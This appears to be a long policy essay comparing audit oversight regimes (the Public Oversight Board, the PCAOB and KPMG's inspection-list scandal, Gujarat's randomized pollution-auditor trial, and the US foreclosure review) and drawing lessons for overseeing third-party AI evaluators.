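The POB could not discipline anyone. A committee of accountants decided what to do about a bad peer review, and it usually asked for training, an outside consultant or closer monitoring. In December 2001 a hearing panel expelled a firm that had not carried out the remedies it had agreed to. Expulsion would have worried a firm with clients that were public companies, because AICPA members who audited such companies had to work for a participating firm. Only state boards could take away an accountant's licence.

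Another AICPA committee looked into alleged audit failures, relying mostly on public documents. It did not meet the accountants who had done the disputed audits, only occasionally read their papers, and could not issue subpoenas. When it suspected an individual, it referred the case to the AICPA's ethics division, which waited for any lawsuits to finish, often for several years. In its summary of 177 closed cases, the committee recorded signs of fraud by management in 65, and in 34 of those it also questioned the auditors' work.

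The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *The Accounting Profession* (2002) that the Public Oversight Board (POB) had no authority over the profession's disciplinary work. In 2000, a panel appointed by the POB had recommended that peer reviewers treat the POB as their main client, but the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) refused. Reviewers continued to address their reports to the firm that had hired them and to the AICPA's committee.

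Bowsher credited the early peer reviews with major improvements at firms large and small. He was partly defending his own board's record, though he was also asking Congress to replace the system. The SEC had sometimes judged in its annual reports whether peer review was effective, but it gave no opinion in its reports for 2000 and 2001.

### The firms withhold the money

In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the POB to review whether firms were obeying the rules against conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a client, and the POB agreed. About two weeks later, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PwC had found more than 8,000 violations, some much more serious than others, and nobody knew whether the other large firms complied any better.

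On 3 May 2000 the AICPA's section for firms with public clients told the Public Oversight Board that it would not pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, called the refusal "the worst incident in my 17 years" on the board. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, said it raised serious questions about the profession's commitment to self-regulation.

In June the SEC and the five largest firms agreed that the POB would carry out narrower reviews. The POB asked the firms for documents in July 2001. By mid-January 2002 it still had not received them, and the two sides had not managed to sign a confidentiality agreement. The POB never completed the reviews.

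Publicity may have helped persuade the firms to resume negotiations in June 2000, but it did not get them to hand over the documents. Levitt could condemn a refusal to pay, but slow negotiation over confidentiality was much harder to criticise because each delay might have had an ordinary explanation. The POB also had no legal power to demand the documents.

The POB's first formal charter took more than a year to negotiate and took effect in February 2001. It capped the POB's annual budget at $5.2 million. The POB told GAO that the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms had suggested the cap. According to Turner, Levitt accepted it to get the firms to sign.

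The limit was more than 50% above the POB's regular spending, but when GAO included special studies, the POB's budget for 2000 came within about $700,000 of it. The POB could therefore easily afford its routine work, and would have been most likely to need the firms' permission for extra money when it wanted to investigate something unusual. Bowsher opposed the limit and negotiated ways to raise it.

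### The clean review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen audited Enron. In late 2001 Deloitte, another of the five largest accounting firms, was finishing its peer review of Andersen. Less than a week before the two firms' final meeting, Enron announced that it would correct four years of audited accounts.

Deloitte extended its review to a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had been mainly responsible for the Enron audit and which Deloitte had not previously selected. It also studied Andersen's policies and training on the kinds of transaction that Enron was correcting. The POB's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review, compared with just over 400 on the review of Ernst & Young in the same cycle.

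Nobody in this process looked at the Enron audits. Shareholders were already suing Andersen over them, and the peer review rules normally excluded audits in litigation. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report at the end of the year, and the POB's staff agreed with it.

Deloitte may have been right about everything it examined. A firm can have sensible policies and competent auditors in most of its offices and still fail badly with one important client. There was also a reason for the exclusion, since the profession's reviews and investigations had no legal protection from the lawyers suing the firm. But it meant that reviewers were least likely to see the audits with the most obvious signs of failure, and 700 hours of oversight could not make up for that.

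PwC also received a clean opinion in its 2000 review, the same year that the SEC announced the firm's 8,000 violations. The reviewer did find things to improve and attached a letter of comments, but someone who read only the opinion would not have known of any problems.

Peer reviewers also had a reason to be lenient, because with only five very large firms, each could expect a competitor to review it in turn. Bowsher reminded the Senate that John Burton, a former SEC chief accountant, had warned in 1978 that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching". No evidence has shown that Deloitte reviewed Andersen leniently, but a clean report from a rival in the same position could not reassure many people after Enron.

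On 17 January 2002 the POB asked the AICPA's inquiry committee to examine the Enron audits. By the time of the POB's final report, the committee had analysed the legal complaints but had not yet met Andersen's representatives. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

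### The board dissolves itself

On the day the POB wrote about Enron, the SEC's new chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a different private regulator. He had discussed it with the heads of the five largest firms in meetings since early December. The POB had asked to take part, and the AICPA had assured it that it would have a say. A few hours before the announcement, the AICPA's president told Bowsher that the new structure would not include the POB.

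The POB's members voted unanimously on 20 January to disband. Bowsher wrote to Pitt the next day that they had made the decision reluctantly but felt they had no other recourse (Bowsher, 2002). They thought staying on would mislead the public into believing that somebody was still overseeing the profession. The POB compared its decision to an auditor's resignation over a fundamental disagreement with a client.

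Pitt (2002) replied that Bowsher was mistaken about the plan and urged the POB to reconsider. Both men may have been sincere. Pitt had left Bowsher a message on 10 January, and Bowsher had called back twice, but they had not spoken before the announcement. The AICPA's president may have described the plan as more settled than it was. However, Pitt had met privately with the firms several times, while he had only exchanged phone messages with the POB, which was supposed to represent the public.

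The POB closed on 1 May 2002. The people who mattered had already stopped consulting it, and its members resigned to make this visible. Resignation is one of the few strong protests available to an advisory body, and the body can use it only once. The resignations also removed the overseer while investors were still trying to understand Enron, so the SEC had to arrange for the POB's executive director to lead a temporary staff.

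It is hard to tell how much the resignation changed, because Enron had already brought accounting before Congress and the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed a huge fraud in June. In July the SEC listed the POB's "ineffectiveness" among its reasons for proposing new rules (Federal Register, 2002). That judgement was rather harsh, since the SEC had accepted the limit on the POB's budget and then left the POB out of the talks. In a separate summary, *Accounting Profession*, GAO considered the self-regulatory system broken and also found that the SEC's own oversight had fallen short.

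### The powers of the new board

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, makes the PCAOB a nonprofit corporation that only an Act of Congress can dissolve. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company in the United States.

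Each year, PCAOB staff inspect the firms that audit more than 100 public companies. They inspect the rest at least once every three years. They choose which audits to look at, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The Act expressly lets them examine audits that are in litigation, so they could have opened the Enron files had it been in force then. It also protects inspection material from use in private lawsuits, which addresses the main excuse for keeping reviewers out.

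If a firm breaks the rules, the PCAOB can demand documents and testimony, fine the firm, bar individual accountants or cancel the firm's registration. A firm that stalled when asked for documents, as the large firms did with the POB, would risk losing its right to audit public companies. The firm can appeal to the SEC.

Public companies and stockbrokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee. For 2026 the fee totaled $306 million, of which public companies were to pay $280.3 million, according to the SEC (2026). Audit firms have no vote on the amount.

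Much of this resembles what the POB proposed in a paper it published while closing. It recommended that a new overseer inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year, have subpoena power, and be funded by fees that the profession could not withhold. The POB also wanted to protect the overseer from the government. Under its plan, the heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would have jointly chosen the chair, and only a two-thirds vote of the new board itself could have removed a member. Congress instead let the SEC appoint the PCAOB's five members, after consulting the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and approve its budget every year. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the restrictions on the SEC's power to dismiss members.

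The Act also tightened the rules on auditors' independence. A firm can no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or run its internal audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes a client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the firm cannot audit that client for a year. The POB had asked for a two-year waiting period and for companies to change their audit firm every seven years, but Congress adopted neither. California considered a one-year waiting period for AI auditors and then dropped it.

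A company still chooses and pays its own auditor, but Sarbanes-Oxley gave the decision to a committee of outside directors, who have less reason than the managers to want a lenient auditor.

| Question | Peer review under the POB | Inspection by the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | The audit firm under review hires another firm | The PCAOB uses its own staff |
| Who pays? | The reviewed firm; firms' dues pay for the POB | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee |
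| Who sets the scope? | An AICPA committee, which normally excludes audits in litigation | The PCAOB, which can choose any audit of a public company |
| Who receives the report? | The reviewed firm and the AICPA committee | The firm and the SEC; the public sees part of it |
| Who may publish? | The AICPA publishes the opinion | The PCAOB, except for criticisms of quality controls that the firm corrects within a year |
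| Who may sanction? | The AICPA can expel a firm; the POB has no such power | The PCAOB can fine, bar or deregister, subject to appeal to the SEC |

### Whether inspection improved audits

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed on American stock markets whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Such companies often use auditors in their own countries, and some governments, including China's, had refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. The study is a partial substitute for a comparison researchers cannot make, between the United States after 2002 and an identical country that kept the POB.

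The auditors who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. They reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Because both groups of companies were listed in the United States, they faced many of the same new rules, so the other reforms of 2002 probably do not explain the whole difference.

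The comparison is limited because governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, and a country that kept them out may also have had weaker courts or regulators. More warnings could mean auditors were catching more problems, or that they were nervous and warning about healthy companies. The lower level of apparent manipulation makes the first explanation more plausible, though researchers can only estimate manipulation from the accounts.

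Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied whether the new oversight made investors trust companies' reported earnings more. If it did, share prices should move more when companies announce unexpectedly high or low earnings. The oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the researchers could compare companies already under it with companies that were not. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once the oversight applied.

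This timing helps to separate the PCAOB's effect from that of reforms that applied to everyone at once. It helps less with changes that audit firms were making on their own in the same years, after Andersen collapsed. In addition, the study measures trust, and having an inspector could have reassured investors even if audits had stayed the same.

Research on how peer review differs from inspection is less favorable to the PCAOB. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after bad ones, so companies apparently learned something from the reviewers' opinions. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found no similar response to PCAOB inspection reports, probably because the public part of a report describes faults in particular audits without grading the firm, and the PCAOB usually keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls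 secret.

Peer review did not necessarily produce better audits. Companies' choice of auditor shows whether they found a report useful, and Andersen's clean opinion would have been misleading no matter how many clients relied on it. But a stronger regulator can tell the public less than a weaker one did, and anyone using the PCAOB as a model for overseeing AI evaluators would need to decide whether to copy its secrecy.

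None of these studies isolates the effect of the power to punish. Audit firms became subject to compulsory registration, outside inspection and the threat of sanctions together, and in the United States they also lost much of their consulting business with audit clients. Inspectors with full access but no power to penalize might have achieved most of the improvement, but the POB's experience suggests that they would have had trouble getting that access.

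### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects only a small share of each large firm's audits, so its results mean little if a firm knows in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four very large firms left after Andersen's collapse, had done badly in inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people responsible for its audit quality obtained confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

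Some of the information came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired, and more came from inside the PCAOB, including from someone hoping for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used it to review finished audits and, in some cases, revise the working papers before the inspectors arrived. After a KPMG partner reported the scheme internally in 2017, the firm told the authorities. In June 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

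This was a limited form of capture. A few PCAOB employees served KPMG, the firm they were supposed to check, while the PCAOB as a whole kept finding fault with KPMG's audits. But the result for the affected inspections was much the same as if the PCAOB had let KPMG choose the files.

The power to punish may even have made this more likely. Nobody had much reason to steal the POB's plans, since a bad peer review usually led only to extra training. When an inspection can damage a firm's reputation and lead to a penalty, the firm has a strong reason to find out in advance what inspectors will check, and an inspector's knowledge becomes valuable in the job market. The same would apply to AI evaluators if a public body began checking a random sample of their work.

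The PCAOB also failed to discover the leak itself and depended on someone at KPMG to come forward. The SEC, which has authority over both organizations, was then able to punish the firm. An overseer that no one supervised might have preferred to handle the embarrassment quietly.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The SEC's control has mattered more since 2025. In April 2025, a House of Representatives committee released a draft that would have defunded the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA monitoring proposed changes to public company auditing oversight*. The PCAOB survived, and on 30 January 2026 the SEC (2026) announced a new PCAOB chairman and three other board members, filling four of the board's five seats in one day.

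The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at the audit firm EY before retiring in 2019. He probably understands how audits go wrong better than most outsiders would, but he also comes from a firm that the PCAOB inspects. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, welcomed the new members with a promise of "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors". *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026) reported that one of them, Kyle Hauptman, took his seat only in August.

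The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% for 2026, to $362.1 million, and reduced the chairman's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. Atkins said the fee works like a tax on companies and brokers, and that the SEC's scrutiny is a check on the PCAOB's considerable power over audit firms. In November the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% less than in 2025, before inflation, and it still needs the SEC's approval.

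The 12 per cent cut is much less severe than the refusal of funds that stopped the POB's reviews, and a regulator can cut costs without doing worse inspections. In August the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The planned closure is more worrying than the savings because the PCAOB exists to protect investors, who are less organised than audit firms.

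The evidence on who will lead enforcement is mixed. In March the SEC began recruiting for its own group to investigate auditors. *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that this group would take over as the main enforcer, though the SEC had not said so. In November, however, the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units, which suggests that it did not expect to give up the work soon (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

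There is a reasonable case for the SEC doing more. By law, the PCAOB must keep an investigation confidential until it settles or decides the case. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that firms therefore try to "slow roll" these cases, so that the public learns of the misconduct only years later. The delaying that frustrated the POB has continued despite sanctions, which have given firms a different reason to delay.

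Firms and accountants can also challenge a directive body in court, which seldom happens to an advisory body. Perera (2026) reports in *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* that three accountants based in Southeast Asia sued the PCAOB in November, claiming that it had exceeded its powers by requiring them to fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions.

The most important change may be Logothetis's plan to have inspectors concentrate less on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). In the spring, Logothetis asked whether the PCAOB should modernise its inspections, and which parts of a delayed new standard on audit firms' quality controls were unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). The SEC approved amendments to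 that standard on 2 November.

The plan could make better use of a smaller budget, because inspectors can read only a few files, while a good system should prevent bad audits across thousands of clients. But it also makes inspection more like the earlier peer reviews. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's system in 2001 and approved it without opening the Enron files. PCAOB inspectors will still be independent of the firms and able to open any file, but how much this access helps will depend on how often they use it.

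## The Gujarat trial of independently paid auditors

A two-year experiment on pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence on how to make auditors truthful than the American accounting reforms of 2002, whose effect researchers struggled to isolate. Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists randomly picked about half of a group of factories and changed who chose, paid and checked their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) found that these auditors reported more truthfully and that the factories then polluted less.

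### Auditors hired by the plants they audited

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court responded to a widespread view that GPCB's inspections were failing by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside organisation. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited for about a day three times a year, took samples of waste water and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and to GPCB.

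The rules already contained several safeguards. GPCB had to recertify each four-person audit team every two years, and team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry or environmental engineering. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. GPCB could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and close a plant that polluted too much. These safeguards achieved little in Gujarat, partly because GPCB's review of auditors was mostly a formality. Lawmakers are now considering or adopting similar protections for AI evaluators.

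Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many audits were not thorough. In the working draft of their paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) estimated that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, with textile plants, which made up most of the sample, at the top of that range. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting. In a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), a GPCB official said that the board had a "gut feeling" about some auditors, "but we had no proof".

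### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the others in the ordinary system.

Plants under the new rules could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned each plant one at random from the certified auditors who had volunteered, and paid the auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees per audit (about $960 then), regardless of what the auditor reported.

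The researchers also introduced back-checks. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within about a week, measuring the same pollutants at the same place in the plant. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but the visits were unannounced.

Because the back-checkers took fresh samples, they could catch invented numbers that a review of the paperwork would have missed. The random choice of readings also kept auditors from being careful only where they expected a check. GPCB saw the results only in summaries of auditors' accuracy, and the results had no consequences for the plants, so plants had less reason to interfere with the back-checks.

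In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. They scored each auditor on how far its readings were from the back-checks, then paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

| Question | Ordinary system | The trial | Statewide rules from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | GPCB's software, at random |
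| Who pays? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool | The plant, at a fixed price |
| Who sets the scope? | State rules | State rules | State rules |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and GPCB | The plant and GPCB | The plant, which must upload it to GPCB |
| Who may publish? | Not specified | The researchers published overall results | Not specified |
| Who may sanction? | GPCB can decertify auditors and penalise plants | GPCB as before; the researchers cut the pay of inaccurate auditors in the second year | GPCB |

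### How much auditors had been hiding

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had a sample of audits in the ordinary system back-checked to compare the two groups. In the ordinary system, an audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a back-check of the same pollutant to show the plant within the legal limit. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

The readings for soot and dust from chimneys show how auditors made up results. In the ordinary system, 73% of audit readings were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of back-checks were. Under the new rules the figures were 39% and 14%, so some auditors were probably still making numbers up. Duflo and colleagues suspect that part of this was laziness, because writing down a figure just below the limit is easier than properly measuring a very clean chimney.

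Auditors gave more false readings for water than for air, even though air samples cost more to collect and analyse. Auditors who only wanted to save money would have invented air readings first, so cost-cutting doesn't explain most of the false reports. GPCB was more likely to punish water violations, and the more often it cited plants for a pollutant, the more often auditors falsely reported it as within the limit. This pattern weakened under the new rules but did not disappear.

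Fifteen of the 34 auditors working in 2010 had plants in both groups. When the researchers compared each of these auditors' work under the two systems, they found about the same improvement as in the full trial. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Screening auditors for qualifications or good character would therefore have missed much of the problem.

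The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the back-checks in this last round typically came 36 days after the audit, and a plant's pollution could have changed by then, although allowing for the delay only slightly reduced the estimated improvement in accuracy. Second, the 130 plants weren't a fully random sample, because the researchers favoured plants in the ordinary system whose auditors also worked under the new rules. The 29-point gap is therefore a less certain estimate for the ordinary system as a whole.

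### The effect on pollution

A few months after the audits ended, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Duflo and colleagues put the average reduction at 0.165 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) in the 2012 draft and 0.21 in the published paper. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

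Pollution varied so much between plants that even a small fraction of a standard deviation matters. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, while back-check readings averaged 191 with a standard deviation of 203. A reduction of 0.165 standard deviations would be about 33 milligrams per litre, slightly more than the legal limit.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and few additional plants got under the limit. This is probably because honest audits put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of severe penalties. GPCB warned of closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit.

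Because the effect was concentrated in so few plants, its estimated size also depends on some extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the draft's estimate fell from 0.165 to 0.114. They had good reason to prefer the uncapped figure, since other samples from the same plants were also very high. Still, the size of the reduction is less certain than the fact that auditors became more truthful.

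A separate part of the project tested whether GPCB could get the same result by inspecting more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the report to the study's funder, describes how retired GPCB staff roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly selected plants, from two to four a year. These plants received more citations, but their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The preliminary estimate for inspections was a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations, too close to the draft's 0.165 to settle whether honest auditors work better than extra inspectors.

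### Which parts of the package worked

The trial shows that the new rules worked as a package, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under them got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together.

The fee also rose to nearly twice what plants usually paid. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone wouldn't have been enough, because an auditor could have kept the extra money and still skipped the work. That seems right, but the higher fee may have been necessary for the other changes to work. With back-checks at the old fee, auditors would have had to do honest work for less than it cost them, and many might have quit.

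The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker because every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. After adjusting for trends, the researchers found that these auditors reported higher pollution readings in the bonus year, which suggests that the bonus made the auditors more honest. But the share of readings they reported as within the limit also rose by about seven percentage points, although more honest reporting should have lowered it. The researchers think their adjustment for trends works badly for this measure. They may be right, but the result is hard to rely on because it depends so much on which measure is used.

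The researchers back-checked audits under the ordinary system only in the last months of the trial, when the bonus was already in force. The 80% reduction in false reports is therefore the combined effect of the bonus and the other reforms, and a government that left out the bonus might see a smaller reduction.

### Adoption by the state

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. The new guidelines require GPCB to assign auditors at random and to have their work double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Since March 2015, software has made the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits a plant. The fee is also set in advance, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which funded the study.

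Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports that the state kept the central pool or the accuracy bonus, and J-PAL says plants pay the fixed price themselves. A plant that can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has lost most of its influence over the audit. But the state also has to keep paying for back-checks, and it is unclear how many it carries out. Both organisations have an interest in presenting the research as a success.

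*Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*, a 2022 report by India's national audit office (CAG), examined 26 environmental audit reports. Only six had calculated the plant's total load of air pollution, and five of those had got it wrong because the auditors hadn't converted some readings into the right units. These mistakes don't show that the reform failed to make auditors honest, because they look more like incompetence than dishonesty, and at least one report concerned a large power company rather than the kind of small plant in the trial. But they suggest that nobody was reading the reports very carefully. A back-check of the original readings wouldn't have caught the mistakes either, because the error came in a later calculation.

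### Factory audits and returning auditors

Evidence from other countries suggests that the problem isn't limited to Gujarat. Large brands often pay for audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them, or make the factories pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. According to a video abstract of the paper (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021), auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also found fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

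This study is much larger than the Gujarat trial, but it can't establish causes as firmly. Nobody assigned auditors or payment at random, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways that are hard to measure. A returning team might also find fewer violations because the factory had fixed some after the last visit. Without back-checks, the researchers couldn't compare auditors' reports with the true number of violations.

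The result on returning auditors is still useful for designing rotation rules. In an earlier summary, Toffel (2015) wrote that reports contained fewer violations when the individual auditors had been to the factory before. A rule that applies only to audit firms, as Gujarat's three-year limit did, would not address this if the same auditors could follow the client to a new firm.

### When shading a report pays

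Duflo and colleagues' draft includes a simple model of the auditor's choice. A lenient auditor attracts repeat business, but risks losing all its future work if the regulator discovers a false report. Leaving bribes aside, shading a report pays when

R > p × L

where R is the extra repeat business that leniency brings, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the auditor loses if caught.

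These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that shading a report in the client's favor brings an auditor 20,000 rupees of extra business, that getting caught loses the auditor 150,000 rupees of future work, and that 2% of shaded reports are caught. The expected loss is 2% of 150,000, or 3,000 rupees, so the auditor gains an average of 17,000 rupees per shaded report.

If back-checks raise p, the chance of getting caught, to 20%, the expected loss rises to 30,000 rupees and honesty pays better. Random assignment lowers R, because a plant can't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The plant might still offer the auditor other work, but if R falls to 2,000 rupees, honesty pays slightly better even when only 2% of shaded reports are caught.

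| Illustrative case | R | p | p × L | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 20,000 | 2% | 3,000 | −17,000 |
| Back-checks only | 20,000 | 20% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Random assignment only | 2,000 | 2% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 2,000 | 20% | 30,000 | 28,000 |

The last column also shows the smallest bribe that would make shading worthwhile for the auditor. If an honest report would lead to a fine of 15,000 rupees, the plant could still profitably bribe an auditor under either change alone. With both changes, a bribe would cost more than the fine, so the plant would pay the fine, or clean up if that was cheaper. Honest auditing therefore reduces pollution only where penalties are large enough compared with the cost of cleaning up.

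The accuracy bonus in Gujarat increased L. An auditor assigned ten plants would have lost 175,000 rupees by falling from the top tier to the bottom. This loss did not depend on decertification, which matters when a regulator can remove auditors but seldom does.

### Applying the trial to AI evaluators

For AI evaluators, R includes future access to models as well as future fees. A pooled fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose would remove the developer's control over fees but not, by itself, over access. A law that lets officials revoke an evaluator's designation increases L. But this has little effect if p is close to zero, and hardly anyone now repeats AI evaluators' tests.

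Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than in Gujarat, where auditors offered more capacity than the researchers needed. AI evaluators are scarce, especially for specialist tests. If only two organisations can properly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the developer knows it will soon work with each of them again, and can reward a lenient one with computing credits or a job offer. The overseer would also hesitate to remove either for bad work, since it would lose half its capacity for these tests. Reducing their pay might be a more credible penalty.

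AI capability tests are also hard to check by repeating them. Gujarat's back-checkers could take another sample from the same pipe and use a standard laboratory method, but the result of an AI capability test depends on the evaluators' prompts, tools, skill and time. If a second team gets dangerous help from a model that the first team called safe, the first team may have been honest but less skilful. If the second team fails to reproduce a dangerous result that the first team reported, the first team could still be right.

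An overseer would therefore have to look for a pattern over many back-checks. Suppose that a second team disagreed with the first in ten cases, and that in eight of them the first report had been too favourable to the developer. If honest errors were equally likely in both directions, eight or more would favour the developer by chance about 5% of the time. But at Gujarat's back-check rate of 20%, a developer that releases a model every two months, with one external evaluation per release, would have only about one back-check a year. Finding ten disagreements would take more than eight years, even if every back-check found one. An AI overseer would need to recheck most evaluations, or combine results from several developers.

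Some AI tests are more like pollution readings, in that someone else can check them. If the developer keeps a copy of the tested model, another evaluator can measure how often it refuses a fixed set of prompts. An inspector can also arrive unannounced and check whether a supposedly sealed test environment, such as Irregular's, can reach the internet.

The accuracy bonus would be risky for more open-ended tests. In Gujarat, an auditor had to measure the pollution properly to match the back-check. But an AI evaluator paid for matching a second team would have a reason to report whatever it expected that team to find, and to leave out surprising results the team might miss.

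## Bank consultants and resident examiners

Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the polluting plants. American bank regulators usually let a bank choose its own outside consultant, even when they order it to hire one because it has broken the law. They vet and supervise the consultant to try to protect its independence. They also keep their own examiners inside the largest banks, which is closer to METR's position at Anthropic.

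### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In 2010 it emerged that mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and repossess homes, had been signing foreclosure documents without checking them. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered 14 servicers to pay for reviews of their foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. Outside consultants were to identify borrowers harmed by the servicers' mistakes, and the servicers would compensate those borrowers.

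GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) reports that the servicers proposed the consultants and the regulators checked their independence. The OCC dismissed one consultant over its independence in May 2012, about a year after the orders. Seven firms supplied the 14 review teams. The regulators also approved each team's plan, published most of the contracts with redactions, held weekly calls and visited the consultants. They supervised the consultants much more closely than anyone supervises an AI evaluator today.

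About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants planned to review more than 800,000 loans. One file could run to over 2,000 pages and take 50 hours. The regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, so the rules kept changing while the consultants worked. One consultant broke its review into about 2,600 test questions and another into 16,000.

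The teams also differed in how many files they sampled. The regulators wanted 95% confidence and a margin of 3 percentage points, but did not specify what error rate the consultants should expect. Eight teams assumed zero, three assumed 3% and three assumed 10%. As a result, some read about 100 files in a category and others read about 370.

A sample of 100 makes sense for a consultant that expects no errors. If 3% of the files were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is below 3%. But the consultants also differed on how many errors should lead to further investigation. GAO compared one that would investigate further after a single error with another that would do so only after five.

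Suppose 1% of the files in a category are faulty. A consultant that reads 100 files and needs one error to investigate further will do so about 63% of the time. One that reads 370 files and needs five errors will do so about 31% of the time. Even if both consultants were honest, identical borrowers would have very different chances of getting help, depending on which consultant their servicer had hired.

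OCC staff admitted to GAO that they had missed some of these differences when they approved the plans. The regulators supervised the consultants constantly but did not make their results comparable. GAO found that only one of the 14 reviews used samples designed to give reliable error rates for particular states, and that the teams' categories were too different to combine easily.

### The cost and the settlement

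By November 2012 the servicers had paid the consultants $1.9 billion, and no borrower had received compensation, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks' Use of Independent* (2017). HousingWire's *The billion-dollar black eye for the independent foreclosure review* reports that Promontory Financial Group earned $927.5 million. Another HousingWire article reports fees of $465 million for Deloitte and $425 million for PwC.

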